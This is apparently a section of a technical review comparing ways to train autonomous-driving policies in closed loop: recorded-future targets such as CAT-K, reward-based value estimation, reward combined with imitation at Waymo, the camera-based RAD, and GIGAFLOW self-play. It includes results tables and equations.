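| Dataset | Collisions, trained on recordings only | Collisions, trained on own drives as well | Off the road, recordings only | Off the road, own drives as well |
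|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

When the car followed a single plan for all six seconds, the two kinds of training gave almost the same results on nuScenes. Frequent replanning raised the off-road rate of the network trained only on recordings from 1.0% to 5.7%. Starting each plan from newer information should help, but replanning also makes the network work from its own output more often. With half-second replanning, the two networks' collision rates were the same for the first 1.5 seconds and then diverged, as accumulating errors would cause.

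Training the network on its own simulated drives reduced the accumulation of errors but did not remove it. After this training, the network still collided more often when it replanned every half-second (3.08%) than when it replanned every two seconds (2.38%).

### When the recording no longer fits

The recorded future is a poor target when the policy has taken a different but reasonable action. Suppose the human turned left at a junction and the policy drives straight on. A few seconds later the recorded car is in another street, and steering towards it would take the policy's car across the pavement. Timing can cause the same problem. If the human merged ahead of a lorry and the policy arrives a second later, the recorded position may be on the far side of the lorry.

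Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, keep the simulated drive close enough to the recording for the target to make sense. Their method is called CAT-K, for "closest among top-K". At each step, it takes the $K$ actions that the policy considers most likely and carries out the one that brings the car closest to its next recorded position:

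$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K}d\bigl(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\bigr)$$

Here $f(s_t,c)$ is the state that action $c$ leads to, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the next recorded state and $d$ is the distance between them. The training target is the action whose resulting state is closest to $\hat s_{t+1}$ among all possible actions, including those outside the top $K$.

At the junction, the policy may rank going straight as most likely and turning left second. If $K=2$ and the human turned left in the recording, the simulated car turns left. It still makes the policy's typical small errors, because the chosen action may not match the human's exactly. With $K=1$, the car always takes the policy's most likely action. If $K$ is large enough to include every action, the car follows the recording as closely as it can, and the method becomes ordinary behavioural cloning.

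CAT-K is a training method for simulated road users that choose among 2,048 short movements. Picking at random from the five most likely movements during training lowered a traffic realism score from 0.758 to 0.648, while CAT-K with $K=32$ raised it to 0.762. Adding small disturbances to the recorded paths did not help. CAT-K's developers attribute this to the fact that such disturbances do not depend on the policy and so produce many states it would never reach.

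Another test applied the method to a policy for a single car. Collisions fell from 5.7% to 4.2%, and departures from the road fell from 0.53% to 0.35%. The test had 880 scenes, so if these rates are shares of scenes, there were about 13 fewer collisions but only about two fewer departures. A version that always followed the policy's own preference had nearly as few collisions (4.3%) but left the road more often (1.4%).

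Yadav and colleagues argue that this guidance is unnecessary for simulated drives. They found no sign of abrupt corrections back to the recorded path, and after their training the policy exceeded the limit on jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) less often. But their drives last only six seconds and begin with the plan closest to the human's, which already avoids most cases like the junction.

Staying near the log may also narrow what a policy learns to do. Hwang and colleagues raise this concern about traffic simulation. They train simulated road users on drives that those road users generate, and make the drives as a group resemble real traffic rather than giving each one a recorded target. An extra term protects less common behaviour. Their model ranked first for realism on Waymo's traffic-simulation benchmark, but they have not applied the method to a policy that controls a real car.

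### Calculating the value of each action

A reward can judge an action in states where no human ever drove. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, showed a simple way to use one with existing logs. They assumed that the world is "on rails", so that other road users move as recorded whatever the car does. A program can then calculate how good each action would have been by working backwards from the end of the recording:

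$$Q_t(s,a)=r_t(s,a)+\gamma V_{t+1}\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr),\qquad V_t(s)=\max_a Q_t(s,a)$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and $r_t$ is the immediate reward. $V_{t+1}$ is the value of the best action available afterwards, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A position outside the lane gives little immediate reward, but steering left from there leads to a better position, so steering left has a higher value than going straight.

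The program did this for a grid of 96 by 96 positions, four speeds and five headings around the recorded car, with 28 possible actions. That comes to about 5.2 million values for each moment of the log. A camera-based policy then learned to prefer the actions with high values.

This method also covers speed errors, which shifted images do not. The policy receives its speed as a separate number, so one image can be paired with every speed on the grid and the right action for each. When trained without extra camera views or speeds, the policy completed 42% of its trips in dense traffic in CARLA, in a new town and new weather. Adding views raised this to 48%, adding speeds raised it to 58%, and adding both raised it to 66%. An imitation method trained on the same recordings completed 12%.

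The logs came from CARLA's autopilot, although the policy never learned from the autopilot's actions. In this test, the policy ran red lights 13.3 times an hour, compared with 4.9 for the imitation method. The reward favoured stopping at red lights but did not penalize driving through them, which may have contributed. Unfamiliar images probably contributed too, because the policy ran slightly fewer red lights than the imitation method in the training town and weather.

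### Penalties combined with human driving

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined a reward with behavioural cloning on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

The first part of the objective is the expected reward $R$ on the policy's own simulated drives. The second is behavioural cloning on the log $\mathcal D$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Both parts affect the policy near the recorded states, but only the reward affects it far from them.

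The reward consists of two penalties. One begins when the car comes within 1 m of another road user, and the other when it comes within 1 m of the road edge. At 0.4 m from a parked van, the penalty is 0.6. The reward does not cover comfort, traffic rules or progress, so the policy had to learn these from the human driving.

To find difficult scenes, the researchers trained a network to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss in a recorded situation. The table shows policies trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road during a ten-second drive.

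| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

MGAIL, the closed-loop imitation method, has no reward for safety. It trains the policy so that the states and actions in the policy's own drives resemble the human's. On the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, which is the paper's headline figure, and 55% fewer than behavioural cloning. Over all scenes, it had only 23% fewer failures than behavioural cloning, and MGAIL did slightly better.

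The policy trained on the reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the human's distance, which shows why the researchers kept imitation. Even the combined policy covered a tenth less distance than the cloned one, so part of its safety may come from driving more slowly. In a smaller experiment, a slight reward for progress got the car moving again with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe.

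The other road users were replayed from the log, so they could not react to the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the closed-loop imitation policy. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of the imitation policy's, a replayed road user ran into the car because it was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might have braked. Imitation reduces this problem by keeping the car near the recorded path, where the replayed traffic still behaves plausibly.

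### Reinforcement learning with camera images

The Waymo policy received exact positions, whereas *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy with camera input, using recorded scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. The policy first learned to detect roads and road users, then to imitate human drivers. It then practised in reconstructions of risky, dense traffic, alternating rounds of reinforcement learning and imitation. Starting with imitation avoids the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning, and continuing it keeps the driving smooth and humanlike.

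RAD penalizes the policy for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human's recorded path, or pointing too far away from the path's direction. Any of these ends the drive, partly because the simulated images usually become poor afterwards. The recording therefore still limits where the policy can go, even though it no longer determines each action.

A penalty also has to reach the decisions that caused it, since a collision may result from braking too late two seconds earlier. RAD calculates for each decision an advantage, which estimates how much better or worse things went than expected:

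$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\bigl(r_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\bigr)$$

$V$ is the network's estimate of the rewards still to come, and $\lambda$ now controls how far back a surprise counts. The policy decides every half-second, so if $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, a collision two seconds after a decision counts toward that decision with a weight of $0.9^4$, or 66%. The penalty for hitting a moving road user applies only to the choice of speed, so it teaches the policy to brake or accelerate, but not to swerve.

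Gao and colleagues report a collision rate about three times lower than that of imitation-based methods. They measured it in new scenes built with the same splatting technique, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with such images, as with SimScale. The other road users did not react, as in Waymo's work.

### Driving without human data

GIGAFLOW, published in 2025, trains a driving policy through self-play, without recordings of human driving. Copies of the policy control all the cars in a simulation and learn from a reward. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion km. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 32 million hours, about 70 times the driving in Waymo's scaling study.

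Each copy trains in the states its own mistakes lead to, which avoids the mismatch between the states a human visits and those the policy visits. The reward also varies during training, so the cars learn to drive in different ways. *SPACeR* (2025) credits GIGAFLOW with showing that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies. A policy can therefore learn to recover from errors and deal with other cars without recordings, at least in simulation.

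The simulation becomes the main source of shift. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained entirely on synthetic maps, with cars that all respond to their controls in the same way. The policy also receives a description of the road and surrounding vehicles instead of camera images. On a real road, a separate perception system would have to supply that description, and self-play does not train the policy to cope with a pedestrian the cameras miss.

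A policy can also adapt too closely to its own copies. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained planners by self-play for 100 billion steps, counted across all simulated cars. It compared how often they collided in traffic made up of their copies and in traffic that followed a simple rule for speed and distance. More training did not close the gap. According to the paper, GIGAFLOW's varied rewards are an effective remedy.

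*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to train driving policies for the Estonian city of Tartu by building on GIGAFLOW's ideas. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through test junctions without collisions. But they ignored stop signs, relied too much on others to give way, and collected reward at traffic-light stop lines in ways the designers had not intended. They also did worse than GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks.

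Human drivers follow conventions that a reward may not include, and a car that breaks them is hard for others to predict. *SPACeR* therefore brings human data back by rewarding self-play policies for behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. *TerraZero* objects to a related method, which adds an imitation loss to self-play, because the loss ties the policy to the recorded behaviour that self-play was supposed to go beyond.

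Self-play can still help train a camera-based policy. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* trains one with a form of DAgger, using a GIGAFLOW policy as the expert and letting the camera policy drive all the cars in a simulated scene. After further training to adapt to realistic images, the camera policy scored 14.6 points higher on HUGSIM than one trained by behavioural cloning. It scored only 3.1 points higher than one trained with DAgger on a single car, so most of the gain did not depend on having several learning cars in each scene. In one example, a car ahead slowed and stopped. The cloned policy had never learned to respond, while the self-play policy slowed early and drove around the car.

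### How the approaches compare

| | Recorded future | Penalties and imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | driving logs and a model of the car's motion | the same, a way to detect collisions and, for camera policies, rebuilt scenes | maps, a traffic simulator, a full reward and a perception system |
| Main weakness | wrong target after a different choice | replayed traffic; goals missing from the reward | driving that suits copies better than people |
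| Gain over cloning or other imitation | 17 to 35% fewer collisions | 55% fewer failures in Waymo's hardest scenes; about two-thirds fewer collisions for RAD | 14.6 points on HUGSIM for a camera policy with a self-play expert |

The larger gains from penalties come from scenes chosen for their difficulty. Over all of Waymo's scenes, penalties reduce failures by 23%, which is within the range of reductions from training on the recorded future. Penalties seem to help most in dangerous situations, where human examples are scarce, while training on the recorded future may be enough to correct ordinary drift.

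Simulated drives are only useful if they contain mistakes to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues had their planner generate eight paths for the same scene, the paths differed by an average of just 2 cm. They therefore trained the planner to avoid dangerous paths they had found close to human ones. This brought its score on NAVSIM's hard set to 4.1% above that of the best comparable planner. The training involved no simulated driving, but all the dangerous paths start from positions that a human driver had reached, so they can't teach the planner how to recover once it has drifted away from such positions.
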